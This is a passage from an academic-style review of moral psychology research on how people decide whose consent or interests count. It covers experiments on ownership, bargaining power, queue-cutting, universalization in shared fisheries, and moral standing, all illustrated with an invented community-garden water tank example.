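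In their reply to the commentaries, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the criticism clarifies the theory's limits and use it to revise their proposals. They group their answers into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. They could drop the claim that people simulate bargains in cases like Hank's and still hold that moral judgement aims at agreement.

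The answer matters for how people identify stakeholders. Anyone who simulates a negotiation has to decide who takes part, and might notice that someone is missing. Someone who applies an exception about leaving the owner better off needs to identify only the owner. That person would then leave out the people across the road without having decided that their interests don't count.

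## Experiments on ownership and bargaining power

In the Hank studies by Levine and colleagues, the neighbour owned the house and could block a deal worth up to $1 million, so either fact could have given him a claim to be asked. Other experiments test ownership and bargaining power separately.

To compare them, suppose the gardeners in the tank example now own the tank together, and Ben owns only the electric pump that lifts water to the taps. If the tank is out of use, Ana can carry water from home, but Carla has no other source. Ana still wants to water at midday, which is against the rule.

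### The right to exclude

Only the owner of a piece of property has the right to use it. Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, in *Ownership Rights*, give the example of a car, which its owner may drive to the supermarket, sell or race in a demolition derby. A stranger who did any of these things might face criminal charges. The owner also has the right to exclude, which means she may keep other people away from her property or let in whomever she likes. This right gives her a veto, and she normally doesn't have to explain how she uses it.

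Legal scholars disagree about how central the right to exclude is to ownership. In *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law*, Katz criticises the common view that this right defines ownership and argues that the owner is the one person who sets the agenda for the thing. On the common view, Ana wrongs Ben whenever she runs the pump without his permission. On Katz's view, she challenges his position mainly when her use conflicts with his plans for the pump.

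On either view, Ben's authority covers only the pump. He can stop Ana from pumping at midday, but his permission does not lift the midday rule, because the water belongs to all the gardeners.

### Reading the owner's intentions

Ana has to realise that something has an owner before she can ask that owner. In *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, Blazsek and Heintz (2025) tested whether people work out ownership from other people's intentions and beliefs. Across three online experiments, 1,246 adults, most of them in the UK, each read a short story in which somebody takes a cheap item, then said whether taking it was wrong and who owned it now.

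The first experiment, with 307 people, varied where an item lay. In one story, Hans takes a newspaper that another train passenger had been reading. The passenger has either got off and left it on his seat, or got up and left all his belongings behind, including the newspaper. In another story, a bowl of strawberries stands in an office kitchen, either next to the salt and pepper or next to a mobile phone. When the item looked free to take, 16% of participants thought taking it was wrong, compared with 70% when it looked as if somebody still wanted it. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54, a large effect. The effect on judgments of ownership was smaller (0.32). When the item looked free to take, 70% said the taker now owned it, compared with 38% when it looked as if somebody still wanted it.

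Blazsek and Heintz conclude that participants read an item's position as a sign of what the other person intended. They think it implausible that people have a separate social norm for every such arrangement. But one broad convention, that things lying among someone's belongings are theirs, could produce the same answers. Either way, the result predicts that most people will think Ana may use the key to the pump if Ben hangs it beside the shared watering cans, but should ask first if he leaves it on top of his coat.

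The second experiment, with 310 people, is closer to a test of consent. The owner of the strawberries has left a note saying "Enjoy!", but in one version the cleaners throw it away before Sarah sees it. When the taker did not know about the permission, 31% of participants thought taking the item was wrong, compared with 11% when the taker knew (V = 0.24). The difference in wrongness disappeared in a regression, so the evidence is fairly weak. The newspaper story also makes the result harder to interpret, because the reader as well as the taker has less reason to think the passenger has gone for good. Still, most people did not condemn the taker in either version. If Ben has told Carla that anyone may run the pump at midday, and Ana runs it without having heard this, most people would probably excuse her.

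The third experiment, with 629 people, varied whether the taker followed a local custom and whether he knew about it. In the invented country of Mebusia, for example, people in green coats get the window seat. About 24% of participants condemned a taker who complied with the custom, and 56% condemned one who violated it (V = 0.32). Blazsek and Heintz found no overall effect of knowledge, and suggest that participants may not have accepted ignorance as an excuse. But 67% condemned a knowing violation and only 45% an unknowing one, so ignorance seems to have been a partial excuse. This difference did not show up in their test because they pooled violations with compliance, and knowing the custom reduced condemnation of takers who complied.

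The answers about ownership are harder to interpret. In the third experiment, 80% said that someone who knowingly broke the custom now owned the item, compared with 45% for someone who broke it unknowingly. Blazsek and Heintz attribute the high figure to noise, but a gap of 35 points between groups of 157 people is too large to be noise. They also acknowledge that participants may have taken "own" to mean "have", which seems likely for a train seat. They report that judgements of wrongness and ownership were strongly linked, but the regression coding they describe contradicts the direction of their percentages in the first experiment. The judgements of wrongness are therefore better evidence of whom people think the taker should have asked.

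People may also disagree, without realising it, about who the owner is. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, American adults judged made-up cases in which ownership might have passed from one person to another. Some gave priority to people's intentions and others to physical possession, and participants overestimated how far others agreed with them. Their views about ownership also predicted who they thought could use, alter or destroy the object. So if Ben lent the pump to the garden ten years ago and never mentioned it again, two gardeners could each be sure who had the veto but name different people.

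### When an owner's veto lapses

People object more to some uses of another person's property than to others, even when everyone knows who owns it. In *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions*, Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues showed 72 children aged three to eight and 72 adults six short stories about a character and somebody else's property. The character only looked at the object or thought about it in two stories, touched it or drew on it in two, and took it home or ate it in the other two. Participants rated each act from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad).

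| Act | Children's average | Adults' average |
|---|---|---|
| Looking or thinking | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| Touching or drawing | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Taking or eating | 3.59 | 3.50 |

The difference in judgments between looking and touching was large, at 1.13 standard deviations for children and 1.64 for adults (Cohen's d). The difference between touching and taking was smaller, at 0.45 for children and 0.64 for adults. Older children judged the severe cases more harshly than younger ones did.

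Smith-Flores and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the utility of a plan is the reward of its outcome minus its cost:

U(p, o) = R(o) − C(p)

They propose that people think of ownership as a special link between an object and one person's utility, so that loss or damage counts as harm to the owner. But the acts they compared also differed in other ways, and a child may have learned that stealing is worse than touching without working out what the owner loses. In early results from a follow-up with 22 children, the children gave the severe acts an average of 3.48 when a non-owner did them and 1.86 when the owner did, so the act alone does not explain the ratings.

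If harm to the owner is what matters, an act that leaves the owner better off should be acceptable even without permission. Smith-Flores and colleagues report that Stonehouse and Friedman (2021) found that both children and adults accepted a non-owner repairing or replacing someone's broken property without the owner's knowledge. *Fixing others' property* (Stonehouse, 2019) describes five experiments in which a total of 480 young children heard about a character who owned a broken object and left for a minute, while a second character did something to it. Children aged three to five said that it was good to fix the object but bad to move it. In two further experiments, children aged four to six found fixing or replacing the object more acceptable than looking at it or moving it. In the fourth experiment, the relationship between the two characters made no difference.

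In the last experiment, children found an objective improvement, such as a repair, more acceptable than a subjective one, such as painting the object a preferred colour. A repair benefits nearly any owner, but a new colour benefits only an owner who likes it. So Ana could probably replace the pump's cracked hose while Ben is away, but she should ask before painting the casing green.

These studies show that people may sometimes skip asking the owner. The repair experiments support imagined consent where the benefit is obvious, but the owner in those stories has not said no, so they do not show whether a benefit can override a refusal. For example, Ben might refuse to let Ana touch the hose because he wants to fit it himself, and people might or might not still let her go ahead.

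The need to prevent harm can override an ownership claim. According to Smith-Flores and colleagues, Neary and Friedman found in 2014 that preschool children let a non-owner use an object to prevent harm, whatever the owner wants. But children thought the owner should keep access to an object even when others had an ordinary need for it, and they upheld the owner's claim more than adults did. The law similarly lets a person enter someone else's land out of necessity, for instance to save a life, according to Open Casebook's *Possession and Exclusion*. American law also stops the owners of hotels and restaurants from turning people away because of their race, religion or national origin.

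If Carla's shed catches fire, hardly anyone would expect her to wait for Ben's permission to run the pump. It is less clear how people would judge her for running it without permission to save her wilting beans. She needs the water and has no other source, but young children would probably side with Ben, while adults might be more sympathetic to her. If Ana runs the pump hard at midday and burns out the motor, people should judge this worse than if she only switches it on, because Ben has lost more. Carla would also lose her whole water supply, but an account of ownership based only on the owner's losses leaves this out, so anyone who used it to identify stakeholders would include Ben and overlook Carla.

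### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Carla's lack of other water also weakens her bargaining position. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, follow earlier researchers in defining one party's power over another by how much the second depends on the first. People depend more on an agreement when they have more at stake in it and when their alternatives are worse.

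Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five preregistered studies with 3,025 people in the United States, of whom 2,802 passed the attention checks. In each story, two men will benefit if one of them does an unpleasant job. In one example, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same well. One of them has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so Sam has more bargaining power. The two conditions differed only in which man asked the other to do the job, or refused to do it himself. Participants rated the request or refusal from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate). Studies 4 and 5 added similar scales for goodness, wrongness, blame and character.

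| Study | Behaviour | Main source of power | Stronger party | Weaker party | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking | Stakes | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refusing | Stakes | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Refusing | Stakes | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | Asking | Alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| 5b | Refusing | Alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

People allowed the stronger party more leeway, but in Study 2 they rated his refusal close to 50, meaning neither appropriate nor inappropriate. The effect was much smaller when his power came from having better alternatives, especially for requests.

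Study 3 tested whether the size of the difference in bargaining power matters by varying how much the weaker man stood to lose. The 754 participants judged his refusal to do the job. In one story, he refuses to go to the airport for a client's signature, although the deal would bring him a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. His refusal scored 25.4, 20.8 and 21.3, respectively. Across all the stories, the difference in scores between the strongest and weakest bargaining positions was negligible (d = 0.06).

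This does not fit standard bargaining theory very well, which predicts that a larger difference in power gives the stronger party a better deal. This is possibly because the jobs can't be divided, so the weaker man does either the whole job or none of it. Participants may also have used a simpler rule, such as "whoever needs it more should do the work". That rule fits all five studies and doesn't require imagining a negotiation.

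In the tank example, suppose someone has to spend a hot afternoon clearing a blocked pipe. Ana has water at home and Carla does not. The results predict that people will find it more acceptable for Ana to refuse the job than for Carla to, and only slightly more acceptable for Ana to ask Carla to do it than for Carla to ask Ana. It should make little difference whether Carla stands to lose ten lettuces or a hundred.

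However, the story most like the tank gives the weakest support. The heating fails in Jason and Ronald's building just before a snowstorm, and one of them has to deal with the repair company. Jason can stay with his partner across town, but Ronald has to stay in the building. Power had no clear effect in this story. In Study 5a, Ronald's request even scored slightly higher than Jason's, though not significantly. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that participants may have assumed that something prevented Ronald from calling the company himself, so he was asking for urgent help. People might see Carla the same way. This is only one story, but it is a reason not to assume that results from business deals carry over to shared resources.

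The studies are also limited because the 12 stories concern pairs of men who interact once, whereas gardeners meet every week and can return favours. None of the stories varies whether the stronger party gained his advantage fairly. Mullen and Bauman argue that a full theory of moral judgement would have to consider whether existing power hierarchies and distributions of resources are just. If Carla has no other water because Ana diverted the stream behind her plot, people might be much less willing to let Ana refuse the job. Le Pargneux and Cushman do not defend the intuitions they found, and the British Psychological Society reports their conclusion that reducing inequality may require people to go against some of them.

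### Bargains and donations

Many people also think that resources should go to those who have least. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, tested when bargaining power overrides this concern. They asked outside observers for the morally best way to divide a fixed amount between two parties, one of whom was better off. A preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants.

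In the first study, the parties divided the amount in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in the second, they could trade with a third party. In both, the observers' answers overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and standard bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the amount was a donation instead, people favoured the disadvantaged party or an equal division. The donation setting closely matched the negotiation, except that the parties' existing inequality gave neither of them bargaining power.

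The Nash solution shows how a bargaining model turns an advantage into a share. In an invented example, Ana and Carla have ten barrels of water to divide. If they fail to agree, Ana can get the equivalent of four barrels elsewhere and Carla gets nothing. If Ana receives x barrels under the agreement, the product of their gains is

(x − 4)(10 − x)

The product is largest at x = 7, so Ana gets seven barrels and Carla gets three. Each gains three over her baseline, but Carla ends up with less because her baseline is lower. Suppose instead that the village council donates the ten barrels and alone decides who gets them. Ana can no longer use her other source to bargain for more. The donation result predicts that observers would give each gardener five barrels, or give Carla more than half.

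Carla's lack of water weakens her position if people see the decision as a deal between her and Ana, but it is a reason to give her more if they see it as a committee allocating the water. Either view could fit a shared tank, since gardeners both swap turns privately and set rules together. Two people who agree on all the facts might therefore disagree about the fair share because one is thinking of a swap and the other of an allocation.

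The pattern seems to hold outside the United States too. The later preprint *Hard bargains and even splits* describes similar studies with 6,304 people in nine countries. Judgements again followed bargaining power when the division required agreement, and reversed when one person made a donation.

These results suggest that power affects how much people think someone should get, not whether that person counts. If participants had thought that the weaker party didn't matter, they would have had no reason to favour them in the donation setting. But these stories, like Hank's, named the parties, so the experiments could not show whether participants would leave anyone out. In real decisions, power may also affect whom people notice, as management researchers have proposed for managers and their stakeholders.

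The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have nothing to bargain with. Carla's bargaining position is weak, but Ana still needs her agreement to divide the barrels. Nobody needs Dora's agreement to anything, and on Gauthier's theory she would not count at all. An observer dividing a donation might give Dora a barrel for her hedge, but one judging a deal between Ana and Carla might never think of her.

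## Experiments on queues and common pools

Most of the experiments so far centre on two people. A queue or a fishery has many users, and someone who wants to bend its rules has to work out which of them matter. The most direct test would describe a shared resource and ask people whose agreement an exception needs. We have found no experiment of this kind. The closest research concerns conventions, such as rules about dress or games. Dahl and Waltzer (2019), in *Constraints on Conventions*, note that conventions are often said to depend on authorities or on consensus. For the gardeners, an authority might be the chairman alone, while a consensus would include everyone with a plot. But people could think that Ana needs every gardener's agreement to change the midday rule and only Carla's to break it once.

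The evidence about exceptions is indirect because researchers have asked people whether somebody may break a rule, then inferred from the pattern of answers whose interests the respondents were considering.

### Reasons for cutting in

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, wrote 25 short stories about people who want to skip a queue. They recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one place: a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In the deli stories, five people are waiting to order sandwiches from the only cashier, and someone wants to go to the front because he has dropped his soup spoon, is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, has come to repair the oven, or just wants a sandwich. In the bathroom stories, one person is about to vomit and another only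 needs to wash their hands. In the airport stories, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

Participants said whether each person could skip the queue. They also rated, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), how this would affect the first person waiting, somebody in the middle, the last person, the whole queue combined and the person who cut in. Finally, they judged how deli customers would fare if everyone in that situation cut in.

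Approval of cutting in varied by degrees from story to story, so participants were not all applying a flat ban. Awad and colleagues also considered a more lenient rule, which lets people go to the front unless they want what the queue is for, such as a purchase at the deli, but it did not explain the variation either. Judgements about the airport differed clearly from those about the deli and the bathroom, which were alike. The reasons for cutting in also differed from place to place, so this difference may be due more to the particular travellers in the stories than to the airport setting.

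Approval was most closely linked to the rating about everyone in the same situation cutting in. This looks like evidence for universalization, but the question also covered more people than the other ratings, since it included later customers as well as those standing in the queue. When a customer goes to the front to report that the bathroom is out of toilet paper, most of the benefit goes to people not in the queue at the time.

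Awad and colleagues thought a person's place in the queue might matter, because an interruption adds proportionally most to the first person's wait, while the last person may decide that waiting is no longer worthwhile. But participants gave the first, middle and last person similar ratings. They seem to have seen the queue as a single group with a common interest, although some may simply have set three similar sliders to similar positions.

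Participants' ratings of how much the person cutting in would benefit did not predict their approval, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants considered only the burden on others. That conclusion is hard to believe, because participants were comparing a diabetic with a man who wanted a sandwich. The reason for cutting in did not noticeably affect the benefit ratings, which suggests that participants took the benefit question to be about time saved rather than need.

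Awad and colleagues did not ask participants about the staff. The cashier has to deal with each interruption, and in the spoon story the customer asks the cashier, not the queue, for a new spoon. Participants may have thought that the cashier could give permission on everyone's behalf. They may also have considered the deli's owner, who needs a working oven, but the survey gave them no way to express either thought.

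Half the participants did the ratings before they judged the stories, and the other half did them afterwards. The order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 stories. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered these effects without prompting, but each order had only about 50 people per place, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What a queue would agree to

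People in real queues also make exceptions. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* (White, Bhui and colleagues, 2024) summarises field experiments in which people mostly turned back those who pushed in without a reason, but were more willing to admit someone who gave a good one. In another study, people were more willing to let a stranger in the more money he offered them. Some people punish queue-jumpers who have not disadvantaged them, so someone who objects to an exception may not be affected by it.

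White and colleagues asked adults whether it is OK for a child to go to the front of a line of schoolchildren waiting for a snack. In one example, a girl who already has her snack wants a napkin. The researchers tested two explanations of the answers, with 48 participants in the first study and 200 in the second, after exclusions.

The first explanation is that people approve when everyone in the queue would agree. A child who is not in a hurry gains nothing by giving way once. But if the same people queue again and again, each may gain from a practice of letting urgent cases through, because each will sometimes be the urgent case. White and colleagues take the exact condition from an earlier model by Allon and Hanany:

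δ / (1 − δ) ≥ [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))]

Here c_H is the cost of waiting for someone in a hurry, c_L is the cost for everyone else, α is the share of people in a hurry, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about future queues compared with this one. Suppose waiting costs a person in a hurry 5 and anyone else 1, and half of all people are in a hurry. The right-hand side is then 1, and the practice is stable if δ is at least 0.5. If only one person in ten is in a hurry, the right-hand side rises to about 2.8 and δ must be at least 0.74, because people who give way now will seldom need the favour. The condition also becomes harder to meet when nearly everyone is in a hurry, since those who are not would be giving way all the time.

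The second explanation is that people protect the purpose of the queue, which White and colleagues sum up as giving the reward to whoever waits for it. The girl with the napkin respects this purpose, but a child who jumps ahead for a snack does not. In the second study, one boy has waited his full turn and received a bag of cookies, half of them crushed. White and colleagues score him as having done all the waiting for half the reward, so letting him back in would serve the queue's purpose.

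Both explanations improved the predictions. White and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. In the first study, the score was 0.9 for agreement alone, −12.5 for purpose alone and −21.2 for both together. The main models' predictions correlated above 0.9 with average approval across the stories, but White and colleagues measured this on the same answers they had used to fit the models.

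Purpose alone did better than agreement alone, which matters for how people identify stakeholders. To check whether a child is getting a reward without having waited long enough for it, participants only have to compare the child's wait with the reward, without considering anyone else in the queue.

The agreement model does include the other children, but White and colleagues assumed that everyone in the queue must agree and never asked participants whether this was right. The model also assigns every waiting child the same small burden, so it doesn't account for a child who is hungry or diabetic. It doesn't require the agreement of the teacher, who hands out the snacks and could presumably tell the girl to take a napkin.

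The participants were all adults, although the characters were children. A paper by White and colleagues on queueing judgements "in children and adults" is under review, according to Sydney Levine's *Publications* page.

### Getting out of line for water

In these stories, participants could draw on their own experience of queueing. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, built a simple video game to present queues that nobody had seen before. Eight players start in a line, and each has to fetch a bucket of water and carry it to some barrels. Participants watch a player leave the line and head straight for the water, then say whether this was morally acceptable.

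In the first study, 58 people watched 21 videos. Four of the seven maps required a line, for example because the only well served one player at a time. The other three had room for everyone, for example along a long stream. When a single player left the line, participants accepted it in 89.1% of trials on the maps that needed no line and in 28% of trials on those that did. No participant rejected every case. On the maps that needed a line, approval rose to 57.3% when three or four players left it and to 72% when all eight did. When all eight left, nobody was still waiting who could lose a turn, but participants still judged leaving unacceptable in more than a quarter of trials.

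Kwon and colleagues also calculated how much longer the players took to get their water than if all of them had queued. The type of map still predicted the judgements after the researchers controlled for this delay. Perhaps participants feared that if one player left the line, many others would follow. In the second study, with 60 people, all the other players had to commit beforehand to queueing or to leaving the line if they could. Participants still accepted leaving the line much less often at a single well (19.7%) than at a long stream (72.1%), although the total time was the same in every video.

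Particular people can still lose out when the total stays the same. When someone cuts the line at a single well, each player they overtake drops back a place, but at a long stream nobody has to drop back. A participant who thought only about the overtaken players would give the same pattern of answers as one who asked what would happen if everyone left the line.

In a third study, 47 people judged videos that stopped before the outcome was clear, and 54 others rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the players felt free to leave the line. Across the 13 maps, the second group's average ratings correlated with the first group's approval at 0.84. This close match does not show that the first group considered what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the line, because both groups could see the same crowded wells and narrow paths.

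In *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (2023), Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further by computing the effects of each move on 39 maps, comparing what happened when one player left the line with what would have happened if everyone had stayed in it. In an invented example of this comparison, three gardeners, Ben, Carla and Ana, finish after 10, 20 and 30 minutes if they queue. If Ana instead slips through a gap ahead of Carla, Ana finishes after 18 minutes, Carla after 26 and Ben still after 10.

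Aggregate welfare is the total time saved, divided by the time the last person would have taken in the queue. The total falls from 60 minutes to 54, so welfare rises by 6/30 = 0.2. Cardinal harm counts only the time lost, divided by the same figure. Carla loses 6 minutes, so it is also 6/30 = 0.2. Ordinal harm is the number of places lost among people using the same water source. Carla drops from second to third, so it is 1. Inequality is the change in the gap between the first and last finishing times, again divided by the last person's time in the queue. The gap shrinks from 20 minutes to 16, so inequality falls by 4/30, or about 0.13. Ana has saved the group time and made the finishing times more equal, but Carla has lost her turn.

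Kwon and colleagues computed universalizability by simulating a world in which every player takes the shortest route to the water while steering around the others, then averaging the change in aggregate welfare over five runs. If all three gardeners rushed to the tap, got in one another's way and finished after 20, 30 and 40 minutes, their total time would rise from 60 to 90 minutes and the score would be −30/30 = −1.

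After exclusions, about 40 people rated how acceptable each move was. For each measure, the table gives its correlation with their average judgement and the correlation for a model that used only the other four measures. The model that used all five had a correlation of 0.891.

| Measure | Correlation on its own | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universalizability | 0.65 | 0.839 |
| Aggregate welfare | 0.73 | 0.854 |
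| Ordinal harm | −0.63 | 0.830 |
| Cardinal harm | −0.67 | 0.877 |
| Inequality | 0.17 | 0.872 |

Universalizability and aggregate welfare both improved the model. Kwon and colleagues describe all five measures as significant, but their results show that cardinal harm was not significant once the model included the others. Inequality had a significant effect, but in an odd direction, since participants judged moves that widened the gap slightly more acceptable.

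The model performed worst when Kwon and colleagues removed ordinal harm. Participants seem to have minded that a player lost her place in line, apart from the time she lost. This is some evidence that they considered the particular people the cutter overtook, as well as aggregate welfare and what would happen if everyone rushed for the water. Models fitted to each participant also support this. Universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of participants, ordinal harm for 59% and aggregate welfare for 51%, so many people must have used more than one.

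It is less clear how participants evaluated the imagined rush. A version of universalizability based on cardinal harm, which counts only the losses, fitted almost as well as the version based on total time, so people may have been adding up everyone's minutes or looking for somebody who would lose out. A separate group rated what would happen if everyone left the line. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the simulation, but also shifted with what had happened when one player left, so the outcome they had seen apparently influenced how they judged the imagined one.

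The game's eight players are the only people who could leave the line and the only people who could lose if someone did. Nobody owns the well or lives downstream. The studies can therefore show that participants imagined outcomes other than the actual one, but not that this changed whom they considered.

### Harmless unless many do it

A common pool, such as a fishery, can often survive if a few people take more than usual, but not if many people do. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this a threshold problem, in which one person's act harms nobody but everyone suffers if too many people do the same. These cases are useful for testing universalization because the other common reasons for condemning an act mostly don't apply.

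In the main story, 20people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has spoken to each of the others and knows that none of them will use it. In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

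In both versions of the story, John's hook does no damage and no rule forbids it. When nobody else wanted the hook, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it, compared with 44% when everyone did. Levine and colleagues based these figures on 608 people, after excluding nearly 400 who failed questions about the story. Many of those excluded had perhaps not accepted that John would be the only one using the hook.

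Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that using the hook was wrong. Levine and colleagues tested this with 250 people by keeping the restraint the same and varying how many hooks the fish population could survive. All the others were interested in the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing, and did not know of any danger to the fish. John's plan was accepted by 51% of participants when more than five hooks would destroy the fish population, compared with 93% when any number of hooks was safe.

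Levine and colleagues express the theory as a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(n) is how well things go in total when n people do the act, and nᵢ is the number who would do it if they felt free to. The formula compares U when nobody does it with U when all nᵢ people do. τ sets how strongly a loss counts, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no loss. With invented values of τ = 1 and β = −1, the probability of approval is 0.73 if there is no loss when everyone feels free to act, and 0.27 if the loss is 2.

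To test the formula, Levine and colleagues asked 350 people to judge John's plan six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 others interested. They set the danger zone at either 4 to 7 hooks or 10 to 13. Of the participants, 55% always accepted the plan and 18% always rejected it. Among the other 27%, approval fell most steeply where the number of interested people reached the danger zone, and the drop moved when the zone moved.

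The formula matched this last group well, and better still when Levine and colleagues replaced an idealised curve with other participants' estimates of how things would go (the Akaike Information Criterion, where lower is better, fell from 621 to 609). They had picked the group because its answers varied, which makes a good fit easier to get, but that selection alone would not make the drop follow the danger zone. The result is therefore fairly convincing for this minority, but it is little evidence about the other 73%. Half of the 700 people recruited had also failed the control questions.

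Children may reason in a similar way. Levine and colleagues told 4- to 11-year-olds about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock for his collection from a path children use to walk home. The participants were more likely to accept his taking one when he was the only one who wanted a rock. The effect was small, and most children who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. Among those who gave different answers, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

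One study tested whose interests people count when they universalize. In its scenario, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. The oil would increase his profits and the fishermen's, but if too many boats use it, the fish will die. John doesn't fish, so he would lose nothing. When the fishermen had no interest in the oil, 71.0% of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 41.7% when they did. This difference suggests that people cared about more than whether the plan would backfire on John.

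So the participants who universalized counted people other than the one acting. But the fishermen both want to use the oil and would be harmed by it. The story has nobody who would suffer from the dead lake without wanting the oil, such as a swimmer or the owner of a café on the shore, so it cannot show whether participants would count someone in Dora's position.

### Who is affected and who might do the same

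Imagined bargaining and universalization can lead people to identify different stakeholders, as another version of the garden shows. Suppose there are 12 plots and enough water for everybody. The tank overflows onto Dora's hedge as long as no more than five gardeners draw water at midday, and none do now. Ana wants to, but her hose can reach her plot only by crossing Carla's, where it will flatten a row of lettuces. No other gardener's hose would need to cross someone else's plot. Eight others would also like midday water but keep to the rule, and Carla does not want any.

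| Person | If Ana alone draws water | If everyone who wants to does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Gains | Gains |
| Carla | Loses some lettuces | Loses some lettuces |
| Eight other gardeners | No change | Gain |
| Dora | No change | Loses her hedge |

To bargain in her head about this one act, Ana first identifies who it would make better or worse off, here herself and Carla. She then imagines what Carla would accept, perhaps a few of Ana's lettuces. If Carla would agree to that, Ana may go ahead. Dora has no part in the negotiation because one gardener's water use doesn't change the overflow.

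To universalize, Ana first describes her act in general terms, as drawing water at midday because it suits her. She then counts the people who would do the same if they felt free to. There are nine, which is more than five, so the overflow would stop. Finally, she asks how bad this would be. Her plan passes if she counts only the gardeners, who would gain overall, but if she also counts Dora, a dead hedge may well outweigh the convenience.

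The eight other gardeners matter to this reasoning because their number determines what happens to Dora. They have no complaint of their own, since Ana's act doesn't affect them and they would gain from a general permission. Here the people who might act as Ana does are different from the person who would suffer, whereas in the experiments on hooks and motor oil they were largely the same people.

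The two methods also treat consent differently. If Ana universalizes, getting Carla to agree does not make the plan acceptable, because the damage to Carla's lettuces is not the main problem. No individual gardener has a veto either, so if only two others wanted midday water, universalization would allow Ana's plan. Under the other method, Carla could still refuse to have her lettuces flattened.

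The contrast is less sharp when people describe the act or the agreement differently. If the principle is "anyone may lay a hose across a neighbour's plot", Carla's loss becomes central and Dora is left out, because hardly any gardener would need to do it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how people move from a single act to the principle they universalize. Ana could also imagine bargaining over a standing permission instead of one occasion. The gardeners would then have to consider the eight others who want the same permission, and somebody might think of the hedge. White and colleagues similarly model agreement as a practice that continues from one queue to the next, so they take their results as possible evidence for both methods.

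The fishing story comes closest to separating the two. If people bargained only over John's act and included only those it affected, nobody could object, because his hook doesn't change any other fisherman's catch. Yet approval fell by 32 percentage points when the others wanted the hook too. A defender of virtual bargaining could answer that the others would refuse to let John have something they were denying themselves. That is possible, but it gives a say to people who lose nothing by the act, so the stakeholders would no longer be limited to the affected parties.

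An experiment based on the garden could vary whether Carla agrees and how many others want midday water. Carla's answer should matter most if people bargain over the single act, while the number of would-be users should matter most if they universalize. It would also help to ask participants whom to consult, as in Hank's case. Someone who names Carla is probably thinking about the hose, and someone who names Dora has thought about how nine gardeners would affect the overflow.

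## Surveys of who counts morally

If someone tells Dora about the midday watering, she can speak up for her hedge, but other affected parties can't speak for themselves. Suppose frogs breed in a pool below the tank's overflow, and the tank fills from a spring that heavy use would weaken over the next 60 years. If many gardeners draw water at midday, the frogs will lose their pool, and whoever has the plots in 60 years will inherit a poorer spring. Ana can't ask the frogs or the future gardeners what they would accept, and before she imagines it, she has to decide whether they could be stakeholders.

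Something has moral standing if its welfare matters for its own sake. A gardener who protects frogs only because they eat slugs is considering only the gardeners' interests. Psychologists have studied moral standing mainly by giving people a list of humans, animals and other things and asking how much each one matters.

### Minds that can suffer

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) proposes that moral judgement rests on a template of two minds, one that acts intentionally and one that suffers. If this is right, we would expect people to give moral standing to whatever they think can suffer.

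Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, tested a hypothesis of this kind outside the usual Western samples. They compared sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, with agency, the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. The 1,255 participants, aged 18 to 74, came from Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, the moral standing participants gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. So Ana's view of the frogs probably depends more on whether she thinks they can suffer than on how clever she thinks they are.

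The link is unlikely to be peculiar to the West, since the result was the same in six very different countries. But Jaeger and Bosten recruited everyone through Toloka, an online platform whose users may not be typical of their countries. Agency could also matter a good deal even if it comes second everywhere. *Animal Images Database*, which presents 120 pictures for research on people and animals, reviews experiments that varied the two capacities separately. An animal's ability to think and its ability to feel each made people more likely to judge it worthy of moral consideration. People tend to assume that animals with one ability also have the other, so a survey alone can't easily separate their effects.

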